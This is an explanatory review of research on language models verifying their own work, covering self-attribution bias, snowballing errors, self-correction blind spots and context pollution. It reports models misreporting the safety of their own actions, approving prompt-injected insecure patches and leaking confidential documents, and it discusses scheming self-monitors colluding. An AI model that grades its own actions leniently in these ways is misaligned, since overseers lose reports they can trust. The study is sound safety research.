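# Self-verification by language models: fresh second passes and verifiers that inherit the conversation

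## What does it mean for a model to check its own work?

Self-verification is the use of a language model to judge work that the same model has produced. The work, called the artifact, can be an answer to a question, a proof, a factual claim, a document or a patch (a proposed change to a computer program). The proposer is the model, or the run of a model, that produced the artifact, and the verifier is the model or run that judges it. A different model can be the verifier, but in self-verification proper one model fills both roles, and the roles differ in the text the model has to work from. The verifier may see the whole conversation in which the artifact was produced, or little more than the artifact itself. Which of these leads to better verdicts, and by how much, is an empirical question that is hard to test cleanly.

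Agents (language models that use tools in a loop with little supervision) now produce findings faster than people can read them (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Accuracy*; Song, 2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*). As a result, models also do much of the checking, and often a model checks its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that review the code they wrote and assistants that decide whether the actions they have just proposed are safe.

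### What a model has to go on

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It relies only on what training stored in its weights and on its context, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as the set of tokens included when someone samples from the model. These tokens come from the developer's instructions, the messages so far, any documents, and tool results.

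A chat splits much of this text into turns. A user turn contains what a person, or a program acting for one, sends to the model, and an assistant turn contains the model's reply. The same sentence can appear in either kind of turn, but the model receives it with a different label in each.

A language model retains nothing between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface to the company's Claude models as stateless, so a program must send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI likewise calls each request to its models "independent and stateless" and has developers rebuild a conversation from alternating user and assistant messages. Some services save developers from having to resend the conversation. Anthropic is testing a feature that stores it until five minutes after the last request, but the model still receives the earlier messages as text in its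 context. Memory in longer projects also depends on text in the context, which the agent saves elsewhere as notes and loads again later. Without such notes, each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", in Anthropic's words, quoted by VentureBeat.

How fresh a new session is depends on what its builder puts in it. When a conversation gets too long, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise it and then starts again from the summary and the five most recently opened files. Anthropic explains that the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, so a verifier that started from it would have a new context window but also a good part of the old conversation. A sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts with a clean window for one task, is much closer to a fresh reader, provided the main agent does not include its own conclusions in the brief.

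A developer can also fill an assistant turn with text that the model never wrote. Experimenters use this to show a model the same artifact once as its own earlier output and once as something a user supplied. Judging is on-policy when the verifier has just generated the work itself, and off-policy when the work comes from elsewhere, even if it appears in an assistant turn.

### One finding, four arrangements

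In an invented example, a hospital analyst gives a research assistant model a table. She tells it that each row is one visit and that she wants to know about any problems in the data before she analyses it. The model reports that the table contains 312 duplicate records. This is wrong because the model matched rows by patient number, and a patient who came twice has two rows. We assume the verifier can always open the table, since otherwise it could only judge whether the claim sounds plausible.

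The analyst might have asked for a confidence rating with each finding. The model then writes the finding and rates it in the same response. When it chooses the rating, its context contains the request, its own working and the finding it has just written.

She can also wait for the answer and ask in the next turn whether the finding about duplicates is right, as people do when they type "are you sure?" to a chatbot. The finding is then in a finished assistant turn, with the working before it, and the question comes from the user.

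She could also open a new session, paste in her original request and the finding, and ask for a check. The new session doesn't include the earlier working, and nothing in the context suggests using patient numbers to look for duplicates, so the verifier must find its own test. The context does still state that each row is one visit, which happens to expose the mistake.

Finally, she could open a new session and give it only the finding, asking it to verify that the table contains 312 duplicates. The verifier then no longer has the remark about visits. It may work out that information from a column of admission dates, or it may match on patient number and repeat the error. Song calls withholding the request "information restriction". How much this hurts verification depends on how much of the necessary context is in the artifact itself. Song's reviewers received whole code modules, tutorials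 and presentation scripts, where a contradiction between two paragraphs is visible in the text. A one-line claim about a table provides much less context.

The published experiments use the same arrangements under other names. Khullar and colleagues have models rate work in the turn that produces it and in the next turn, and compare both with a baseline in which the work appears in a user turn of a new context. For code, that baseline includes a description of the bug the patch should fix, so it resembles the new session with the request. Song compares review in the next turn with both kinds of new session.

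### Fresh and inherited context

The same model given the same context may return different verdicts on different runs, so the things to compare are probabilities. Write *a* for the artifact, *v* for the verdict and *G* for the transcript of the conversation that produced the artifact. Adapted from the notation of Song, who writes of findings where a single verdict is at issue here, the two cases are:

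- fresh context: P(*v* | *a*)
- inherited context: P(*v* | *a*, *G*)

The vertical bar means "given". A model that rates its work in the same response, or checks it in the next turn, inherits the conversation. A new session that receives only the finding is the simplest fresh context. Adding the original request *r* gives P(*v* | *a*, *r*), which is still a fresh context because someone chose to give the verifier *r* and leave out the rest of the conversation.

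The weights are the same on both lines, so with one model any systematic difference must come from what the context contains and how it is laid out. The transcript can help, since it may hold tool results or a source that settles the matter. It can also hold the bad argument that led to the error. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having more information, because it could give the irrelevant parts no weight. If actual verifiers do worse with *G* than without it, that is a fact about how language models use text, and only experiments can establish it. (The tool loop, in which a model keeps its reasoning history in order to carry on with a task, conditions on the past as well, but for a different purpose.)

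The notation does not show whether *a* is in a user turn or an assistant turn, or how the verifier's instruction is worded, and both matter when reading the experiments. A new session that contains only the artifact lacks both the transcript and the request, so comparing it with the next turn cannot separate their effects, a difficulty Song acknowledges in his own design. Including the request in the new session makes the comparison cleaner, though the artifact still usually moves from an assistant turn to a user turn.

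### Measuring a verifier

To compare arrangements, experimenters need work whose correctness they already know. Khullar and colleagues ran software tests on the patches in their code-correctness experiment. Song used documents and programs with planted errors. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) used mathematical solutions that human annotators had marked step by step.

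Two rates describe a verifier that answers yes or no. The detection rate, also called recall or the hit rate, is the share of wrong artifacts the verifier flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct artifacts it flags as wrong.

Suppose a proposer delivers 100 findings, 20 of which are wrong, and the verifier has a 60% detection rate and a 15% false-alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
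|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right findings | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The verifier flags 24 findings, 12 of them wrongly. Of the 76 findings it keeps, 8 are wrong, so the share of errors has fallen from 20% to 10.5%. Whether this improvement is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 12 good findings it flagged. A person could recheck them with an hour or so of reading, but a program that deletes them would discard 12 true results.

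Precision is the share of flags that are justified, in this case 12 out of 24, or 50%. It depends heavily on how many errors there were to find. With only 5 wrong findings in the hundred, the same verifier would raise about 3 justified flags and 14 mistaken ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 18% although it had become no worse at its job. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

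F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the table above, it is 0.55. Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 80%, the same as for a verifier that never flags anything. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, distinguishes the two, at 72.5% for this verifier and 50% for the one that flags nothing.

Studies often use F1 when the verifier returns a list of errors in a long document. A false-alarm rate can't easily be defined there, because the document has no fixed number of correct places that a reviewer could wrongly flag. Song therefore matches each reported error against the planted ones and counts every unmatched report as false, even if it identifies a real error that nobody planted, which can make the measured precision too low.

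A verifier can also flag faulty work for the wrong reason. Mazaheri and Mazaheri count a detection whenever the model calls a faulty solution incorrect, even if it doesn't locate the faulty step. Chen and colleagues separately record whether the verifier named the requirement that the work violated.

### Discrimination and threshold

A verifier that raises fewer false alarms in a new setup may have become better at telling correct work from incorrect work, or it may just flag less work overall. Mazaheri and Mazaheri therefore treat the detection rate and the false-alarm rate together as the minimum needed to interpret any change. Chen and colleagues warn that a judge that rejects more work may only have become more likely to reject any work, whether or not it is correct.

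Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, separates the two. It supposes that every artifact gives the verifier some amount of evidence of error and that the verifier flags whatever exceeds its threshold. Wrong artifacts give more evidence on average, but the two groups overlap. In the standard version each group follows a bell curve and both curves have the same width. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in units of that width. The threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual estimates:

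d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the verifier of the 100 findings, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(15%) is −1.04, which gives a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0.39. A positive c means the verifier is biased towards passing work.

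If this verifier becomes stricter but no better at telling wrong findings from right ones, d′ stays at 1.29 while c moves, in this example, to zero. Its detection rate rises to about 74% and its false-alarm rate to about 26%. It catches 15 of the 20 wrong findings and flags 21 of the 80 right ones, and errors fall to 8% of the findings it keeps. Someone who counted only the errors caught would think the verifier had become better at checking, although only its strictness changed.

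Two models can score about the same on discrimination and still need opposite corrections. On a benchmark that tests whether a model calls a tool at the right times, Dong and colleagues found balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma rarely called the tool, even where it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

Dong and colleagues point out that the threshold c, when computed from yes-or-no labels, depends on the mix of examples in the benchmark, so a threshold measured on proofs is hard to compare with one measured on patches. Changes in discrimination, d′, are harder to detect than changes in c. In Mazaheri and Mazaheri's design, which measures the two rates on separate sets of artifacts, the standard error for a change in d′ is exactly twice that for a change in c. If such a study finds a shift in threshold but none in discrimination, discrimination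 may still have changed.

Verifiers that give a rating instead of a verdict need one more measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the probability that the verifier rates a randomly chosen wrong artifact as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Under the bell-curve assumption, a d′ of 1.29 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, adding one point to every rating leaves it unchanged, even though more bad work would then clear a fixed pass mark. A single change in the set-up can also shift both discrimination and threshold. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) found that raising the temperature,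 the setting that governs how randomly a model picks its next token, had this effect over 168,000 trials with three models.

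## Does a model judge its own work more kindly inside the conversation that produced it?

A clean test of this question keeps the artifact identical, word for word, and changes only its position in the verifier's context. If a model rates the same patch higher when it appears in the model's own turn instead of a user turn, the patch's quality cannot explain the difference. Khullar and colleagues ran such a test in March 2026. They use the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate an action as more correct, or less risky, when the prompt implies that the model took the action itself.

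This is easily confused with self-preference, which concerns the choice among different texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, a model scores several summaries of the same article, including its own. If GPT-4 gives its own summary 3.0 and Claude 2's summary 2.0, Claude 2's normalised score is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4, where 0.5 would mean that GPT-4 rated the two equally. Such a gap can arise without bias. GPT-4 may have written the better summary, or its developer may have trained it both to write in a certain style and to rate that style highly. A model that cannot solve a problem may also endorse its own wrong answer because it would mistake that answer for a correct one whoever wrote it.

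None of these explanations works when the text stays the same, and self-attribution bias can also occur with almost no self-preference. On the discussion forum LessWrong, Khullar and colleagues report that models were hardly any more lenient towards their own patches when every patch appeared in a user turn of a new context. The leniency appeared when the patches were moved into the assistant turn. Using a second model is therefore the obvious remedy for self-preference, but giving the same model a new context may be enough to counter self-attribution bias.

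### One patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues compared ratings from two formats with a baseline in which the model rated the artifact in a new context, without being told who wrote it. In the same-turn format, the model rated the artifact within the response that contained it. In the previous-turn format, a user message asked for the rating afterwards. Rewording the baseline prompt, for example to ask the model to judge "objectively" or "fairly", changed the ratings very little.

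The paper tests Claude models from Anthropic, Gemini and Gemma models from Google, and GPT models from OpenAI. It reports ten models but names eleven, and the newest date from August 2025.

The code-correctness setting uses SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The researchers chose bugs that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to fix, so that wrong patches would be common. Each model wrote a patch and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale, and the project's tests determined whether the patch worked.

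For the code-risk setting, the researchers planted comments in the program files that looked like notes from the project's maintainer and steered the model towards something unsafe, such as an insecure system command or a software dependency not pinned to one version. This is a prompt injection, text hidden in a model's material that the model then treats as an instruction. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model had followed the planted comment, so every patch had a security flaw. The model then had to rate each patch's risk or decide whether to approve it. Because the set has no safe patches, this setting measures missed detections but not false alarms.

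Two further settings involve actions on a computer. The first has 200 prepared scenarios, half with phishing or scam emails and the rest with fake technical support, malware pop-ups and genuine system notifications. The researchers wrote the actions in advance, so the judgements are off-policy, meaning that the models judge actions they did not generate. In the second setting, an assistant under threat of replacement handles a company's email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders. Here the models judge their own actions.

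### Wrong work gains the most

In the code-correctness setting, the AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. Given one failing and one passing patch, the verifier ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a new context, 8% when asked in the next turn and 11% within the same response. Under the bell-curve assumption, discrimination (d′) falls from about 3.3 to 2.0 and 1.7. The inherited context therefore made the verifier worse at telling failing patches from passing ones, since a uniform increase in leniency alone would not have changed how it ranked them.

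The order changed because failing patches gained more than passing ones, which moved the two groups closer together. The scale may explain part of this, since a patch already rated 9 cannot gain much. The cause makes little difference to someone who uses the ratings to decide what to merge. If they merge every patch rated 7 or higher, for example, they will merge a failing patch that rises from 5 to 7, while they would have merged a passing patch that rises from 9 to 10 anyway.

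An AUROC of 0.99 is remarkably high for bugs chosen because they were hard, and the ratings call for some caution. A reader of the LessWrong post noticed that nearly all the models scored GPT-5's patches lower than those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, and wondered whether the ratings were very informative. This doesn't refute the AUROC, because a verifier can separate good patches from bad ones by the same model and still misjudge the difference between two models. But it suggests that an AUROC of 0.99 shouldn't be expected on other tasks.

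In the code-risk setting, the bias also affected decisions. In one configuration, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted comment if it was presented as the model's own work.

The largest individual shifts occurred in the computer-use settings. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a real disclosure of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. Random noise would have produced roughly equal numbers of both.

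Two features of the design make the size of these shifts less certain. The baseline asks the model about a hypothetical action, while the self-attributing formats ask about one that has already happened, and a model might judge a plan more severely than a finished act regardless of who was responsible. The researchers also excluded cases in which the model refused to accept that it had done something harmful or replaced the action with a safer one. Those cases may include some of the strongest disapproval, which would make the remaining sample look more lenient than the whole.

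Khullar and colleagues found the bias in every model, although not in every combination of model and setting. Their data do not establish which inherited format is worse. They conclude that the effect is strongest when a model writes and rates in the same turn, and the AUROC figures support this. But their plot of approval decisions shows that approvals of unsafe patches rose most in the previous-turn format, and their essay results also show the greatest rise in that format. In the code settings, the fresh context did better than both inherited formats.

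### What triggers the leniency

Khullar and colleagues tested whether a model rates work more leniently when told that the work is its own. They presented the same insecure patches in the baseline format and varied only whether the prompt attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. When the model instead rated a patch it had just written, in the same conversation, its risk ratings fell well outside that range.

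In an earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models rated the risk of clicking a phishing link about 20% lower after the researchers had forced them to click it. The abstract attributes this bias to actions that models "think they have just taken". The later experiments suggest that the bias comes from the structure of the conversation rather than from stated beliefs about authorship. They give no reason to expect that telling a model in the next turn that someone else wrote a patch would restore the baseline rating, because the patch would still be in the assistant turn.

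The second diagnostic result is that the increase in ratings depends on who actually wrote the patch. Each model rated its own patches and those of all the others, and Khullar and colleagues calculated how much the rating rose from the baseline to the previous-turn format for every pair. The large increases occur mainly when a model rates its own patch. This counts against the idea that the baseline prompt merely sounds stricter, because a stricter prompt would lower the scores of every model's patches. The position of the text is also only part of the cause, since a different model's patch in the same position usually gains much less.

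A developer who tests a verifier on a fixed set of examples can therefore miss the problem. The AUROC for off-policy patches was 0.99 in both self-attributing formats, as good as the baseline. The developer might set a pass mark based on that figure and then use the verifier on a model's live output, where the AUROC is about 0.9. The plot compares GPT-5 rating its own patches with Claude Sonnet 4 rating those same patches, so the 0.99 and 0.89 results differ in the verifier as well as the origin of the work. The full grid of models is better evidence for the general claim.

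The prepared computer-use scenarios still produced substantial shifts, even though they were off-policy. For essays on ethical dilemmas, also off-policy, the direction varied by model. When essays appeared to be its own, Claude 3.5 Haiku rated them 0.74 points more favourably on average, while Gemma 3 27B rated them 2.42 points less favourably. Seven of ten models became more critical on average. Khullar and colleagues nevertheless write that self-favouring shifts were more common in this setting, which fits the averages only if there were many small favourable shifts and fewer but larger critical ones.

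In the third diagnostic, the researchers varied how many hidden reasoning tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use before rating the risk of its code. More reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Where the bias did weaken, they suspect the cause was indirect. The service removes the model's earlier reasoning from the context, so after long reasoning the visible conversation looks less like the process that produced the patch, which makes the rating somewhat off-policy.

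Safety researchers worry that a model with hidden goals, if used to monitor itself, could collude by deliberately approving its own harmful actions. Khullar and colleagues show that models very unlikely to be scheming can produce a similar pattern of approvals. Lenient verdicts on a model's own actions are therefore weak evidence of intent to collude, and they can be unreliable even without that intent.

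Khullar and colleagues used simple prompts and short conversations. They did not test long tasks with many turns or automatically summarised transcripts, and they had few examples of models taking seriously harmful actions of their own accord. The bias could be larger in long sessions, where a model has far more of its own work in view, or smaller if the relevant action is far back in the conversation. Their same-turn tests may understate the effect, because the model had not also been asked for a rating when it produced the artifacts.

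### Errors that a model can recognise elsewhere

A lenient verdict might reflect ignorance, since a model that does not know a patch is broken will approve it wherever it appears. Well before the work on self-attribution, researchers had looked for errors that a model does have the knowledge to recognise. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps, such as whether a number is prime. The models gave their answer in the first token more than 95% of the time and then had to justify it. When asked about 9677, which is prime, GPT-4 answered that it was not and offered the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9685.

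The researchers then opened a new session and asked about the supporting claim alone, in this case whether 9677 is divisible by 13. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. In the 2024 version, Zhang and colleagues added Llama 2 70B, which rejected 94%. Their explanation is that the wrong answer stays in the context and the model keeps its later text consistent with it. One early error then leads to others that the model would not otherwise make, which they call snowballing.

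This study showed that models often had the knowledge to reject what they had just asserted. People sometimes cite it as evidence for checking in a fresh session, but it did not measure how much a fresh verifier gains over one that inherits the conversation, because the model never checked the same claim within the original conversation. The question in the new session was also easier, since it was about one factor instead of the number's status. All the claims checked there were false, so a verifier that answered "no" to everything would have scored 100%.

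The problem also depended on whether the models reasoned before answering. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think step by step before it answered, its average error rate on the three kinds of question fell from 83% to about 4%. Even with this instruction, both GPT models were wrong more than half the time when several such questions were combined into one.

Snowballing also appears in more recent models that write longer factual answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) studies Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times as likely in the largest. Using only these mixed answers excludes topics the model knew nothing about. It can't fully rule out that hard facts come in clusters,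 because nobody experimentally changed the first claim.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) intervened by placing an error either in the model's own response, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, to which the model replied in a new turn. The question, the error and the surrounding text are identical in both versions. If the model's own turn already contains the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, the model may just end its turn. When the same statement is in the user's message, the model explains that the answer is 2.

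The benchmark has three sets of problems: 286 trivial questions with a simple mistake in the answer, 1,313 school mathematics problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with real errors from model-written solutions. Tsui counts a success when the model reaches the right final answer despite the error, and he defines the blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − P(right answer | error in the model's turn) / P(right answer | error in the user's message)

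Llama 3.1 8B, for example, reached the right answer to 65.2% of the school problems when the error came from the user and 1.9% when the error was in the model's own turn. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. A blind spot of zero means the error's position makes no difference, and a negative value means the model does better with errors in its own turn.

Across 14 open models that do not use extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This is the average proportion of their success with the user's errors that models lose when the same errors are in their own turn, not the proportion of errors they miss. Because it is a ratio, it is a poor guide to how often a model succeeds. On the harder problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 89%, but it solved only 18% of them even when the error was the user's. The models also varied widely. On the trivial questions, the two Llama 4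 models recovered from about 95% or more of the errors in their own turn, while Qwen3 32B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from fewer than 1%.

Most closed models do not let outsiders write part of the assistant's response, so Tsui could test only two of them, both from Anthropic. The blind spot averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected nearly all the errors in the user's turn but only 43% of those in its own. Four open models showed a similar gap, 62.8% on average, on puzzles about logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects.

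The benchmark's main weakness for studying self-verification is that it measures whether a model recovers from an error without being asked to check for one, which is different from the verdict the model would give on request. Tsui also notes that moving an error to the user's message changes both the role label and the turn in which the model responds, and his design cannot separate their effects.

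The effect looks much smaller for errors that models really made. Tsui took mistakes that three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them to the same models as user text. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They were evidently able to correct those errors, so the figure is a lower bound on the share they had overlooked. They may have been unable to fix the rest wherever the text appeared. When small models make their own mistakes, they are probably near the limit of their knowledge, whereas someone else's arithmetic error is often well within it. The 64.5% average is therefore a poor guide to how many real errors models would correct if those errors were presented as user text.

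### What one word changes in the same context

The most awkward result for a simple preference for fresh contexts comes from the same benchmark. Tsui left the error in the model's turn, added the word "Wait" after it and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Averaged over the 14 models, the share of right final answers was:

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder problems |
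|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| The same, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| Error in the user's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less than "Wait". Adding "Wait" leaves the conversation, the error and its position unchanged, so none of them can have made correction impossible. The models lacked something to trigger the correction.

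However, every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so making a model more doubtful can only help. The experiment does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer, so the word may have made the model better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or just more likely to doubt any answer.

Tsui traces the missing trigger to training data. In each of the five ordinary instruction datasets he examined, at least 95% of the examples contained no more than one correction word such as "Wait" or "However", and the median was zero. Two large collections of text from reasoning models had medians of 30 and 170 per example. He then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 short reasoning texts from one of those collections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. The test problems were mathematical but almost none of the training texts were, so the model seems to have learned a habit of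 correction more than relevant knowledge.

He also looked for the effect of position inside two small models. For each, he calculated the average difference between the model's internal state when the error was in its own turn and when it was in the user's message. Shifting the state of Llama 3.1 8B towards the user version, without changing the text, raised its success on school problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equal shift in a random direction had no effect. The conversational role therefore causally affects performance, at least in models of this size. Adding "Wait" helped more but hardly moved the internal state in that direction, so the two interventions appear to work through largely separate mechanisms.

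*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) provides further evidence that the role label matters, this time in agents, whose contexts contain more kinds of text than user and assistant turns. Agents explicitly corrected a false claim much more often when it appeared in a user message, a tool result or a memory entry than when the identical claim appeared in their own recorded thoughts. The paper recommends relabelling as a diagnostic tool but cautions against relying on it as a defence.

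Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, mostly had a small blind spot in Tsui's tests, and sometimes a negative one. Many continued after the error with "Wait" or "But" unprompted. Qwen3 32B allows a direct comparison because the same weights can run with reasoning on or off. With an error in its own turn, it reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off, 79.3% with "Wait" added and 89.4% with reasoning on. The exceptions included a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, which had a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions.

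This seems to conflict with Khullar and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, but the tasks differ. Tsui's models met the error while still working on a problem and could revise the answer, whereas the models in the code-risk experiment were grading a patch they had already finished. A model may be good at correcting its reasoning while working on a problem and still grade its finished work generously.

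The two studies also disagree about text the model did not write. Tsui found large effects with errors he had inserted, while Khullar and colleagues found that most of the bias disappeared with off-policy text. A likely reason is that Khullar and colleagues' previous-turn format ends with an explicit request for a rating. When the model did not write the patch, that request may prompt an evaluation it would not have begun unasked, much as "Wait" does. When the model did write the patch, the request was not enough to restore the baseline rating. No experiment has yet varied both the request and the origin of the error, which would test this explanation directly.

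## What in the inherited conversation shifts the verdict?

An inherited context differs from a fresh one in more than the artifact's position in the assistant turn. In the hospital example, the transcript is longer than a new session and includes the steps that led to the mistaken duplicates. It may also include the model's verdicts on other findings, or a remark from the analyst that she expects the data to be messy. Any of these could change the verdict, and separating their effects requires keeping the question fixed and editing one part of the history at a time.

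### Earlier claims

Models sometimes carry parts of an earlier reply into a later one where they no longer belong. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call this context pollution. In one real conversation, a user asked for clustering code based on UMAP, a method for reducing data to a few dimensions, and three turns later asked to switch to another such method, t-SNE. With the earlier reply in its context, the model kept the Jaccard distance metric from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct t-SNE code.

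The researchers took conversations from two public collections and had four models, the strongest of them GPT-5.2, answer the user's later messages with different amounts of history. The models saw either the full history or one of four reduced versions: only the last exchange, only the user's messages, the user's messages with a one-sentence summary of each reply, or no history. GPT-5 compared the answer from each reduced version with the answer from the full history. It saw the whole conversation and could declare a tie, and its choices agreed with those of human annotators at least 90% of the time. Answers based on the one-sentence summaries were often as good as those based on the full history, and sometimes better. Dropping the model's replies altogether lowered quality slightly, and deleting the whole history lowered it a lot.

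To estimate how common context pollution is, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label GPT-5.2's answers in 150 conversations. It found pollution in 104 of 729 turns, or about 14%. Most cases involved an answer that followed an earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction, reused code that no longer fitted, or repeated an invented fact. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies in these 96 cases with unrelated text of the same length, and every case disappeared. (In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, apparently taking the filler for its own work.)

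This result is somewhat inconclusive because a model can't repeat an invented fact that is no longer in its context, and some of the flagged answers might have had no errors on a second run even with the original history. But it shows that the same amount of text is not enough to produce the errors. The experiment also doesn't measure how a model judges an old claim, since it tested answers to new requests.

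In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) started with factual questions that a model answered correctly under two different wordings of each question. A user then insisted on a particular wrong answer for up to four turns, first by contradicting the model and finally by citing a trusted reference. As soon as the model adopted the wrong answer, the researchers saved the conversation. They could then ask the original question again from that point with different parts of the history removed.

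In their best-controlled comparison, the final message was always the original question followed by an instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge, "disregarding any prior claims". The random seed was also the same for each version of a conversation. The number of correct answers was:

| History before the final question | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B | DeepSeek-R1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the false answer | 16 of 46 | 27 of 31 | 30 of 34 |
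| The question and the model's first, correct answer | 32 of 46 | 31 of 31 | 34 of 34 |
| The question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 of 46 | 30 of 31 | 33 of 34 |
| Nothing | 41 of 46 | 29 of 31 | 32 of 34 |

Llama lost more than half of its correct answers when it saw the history, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore it. Seventeen of its 30 failures repeated the false answer, and most of the rest did not clearly endorse it. The other two models lost about 9 or 10 percentage points relative to the neutral history, and neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With so few conversations, the experiment could easily miss a moderate effect, but it does rule out one as large as Llama's in these two models, which had mostly recovered as soon as they were asked again.

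In the second row, Llama oddly did worse with its own correct answer in view than with a neutral acknowledgment. Perhaps the instruction to disregard prior claims also led it to disregard a correct one, although the difference between the correct-answer condition and the empty history was not significant after correction either.

The full history contains both the user's false claim and the model's acceptance of it. An earlier set of runs on the same 46 Llama conversations helps to separate their effects. With the full history, Llama gave 7 correct answers. Replacing the user's last push with neutral text, but keeping the model's false answer, raised this to only 9, while deleting both raised it to 20. The model's own concession therefore seems to have lowered accuracy more than the final message that prompted it. Removing all the pressure gave 23 correct answers, and an empty history gave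 42. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the full-history result rose from 7 to 16 when the researchers repeated the test under a corrected protocol.

How the history presents the false claim also matters. Across 167 saved conversations with Llama and Qwen, the models gave the false answer in 70 cases when the history asserted the claim, and in 13 when the history presented it as an unverified quotation. Llama accounted for most of the difference. Calling the quotation unverified also signals that the claim may be wrong, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model's commitment to it.

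Larger models showed no general benefit from a reset. Dutta and colleagues also tested six models with 20 to 120 billion parameters through commercial services. These models adopted the false answer much less often. In the 87 cases where they did, they answered correctly 79 times with the history in place and 75 times in a new session. The two prompts differed in wording, so the small gap in favour of the history means little. But a larger model may recover from an error that a 3-billion-parameter model cannot, even with the history in place.

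Discarding the history also discards any correct information in it. In a further test, each time a model changed its answer, a program asked it the question twice in new sessions, with different wording each time. If the two answers agreed, the program used them, and otherwise it gave no answer. This reduced persistent false answers from 2 in 200 to none. In a separate 200 cases where the user's correction was true, it reduced correct answers from 163 to zero, because the new sessions never received the correction.

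### Earlier verdicts on other work

A verifier that checks many artifacts in one session also inherits its own earlier verdicts. Mazaheri and Mazaheri tested whether those verdicts affect its judgement of a new one. Before the verifier received a mathematical solution to check, its context held a finished episode in which the same model had audited a different solution and then responded to a request to repair it. The text of the new task was identical in every condition. All the solutions in this part of the study were correct, so any error the model reported was a false alarm.

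A control condition replaced the episode with an exchange of the same length about a task that was not an audit. Without this filler, a change in the false-alarm rate might only mean that models behave differently after any conversation at all. The researchers tested three models with five wordings of the instruction. For the main wording, the results were:

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Ministral-3-14B |
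|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate with no earlier conversation | 18.5% | 23.2% | 69.1% |
| Effect of the filler, in points | +1.6 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Effect of the episode compared with the filler, in points | −4.0 | −3.6 | −8.8 |

The filler had almost no effect on two of the models and slightly raised false alarms on the third. The audit and repair lowered false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the audit and repair lowered them at least as much as an explicit instruction to be lenient, which lowered them by only 1.8 points, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

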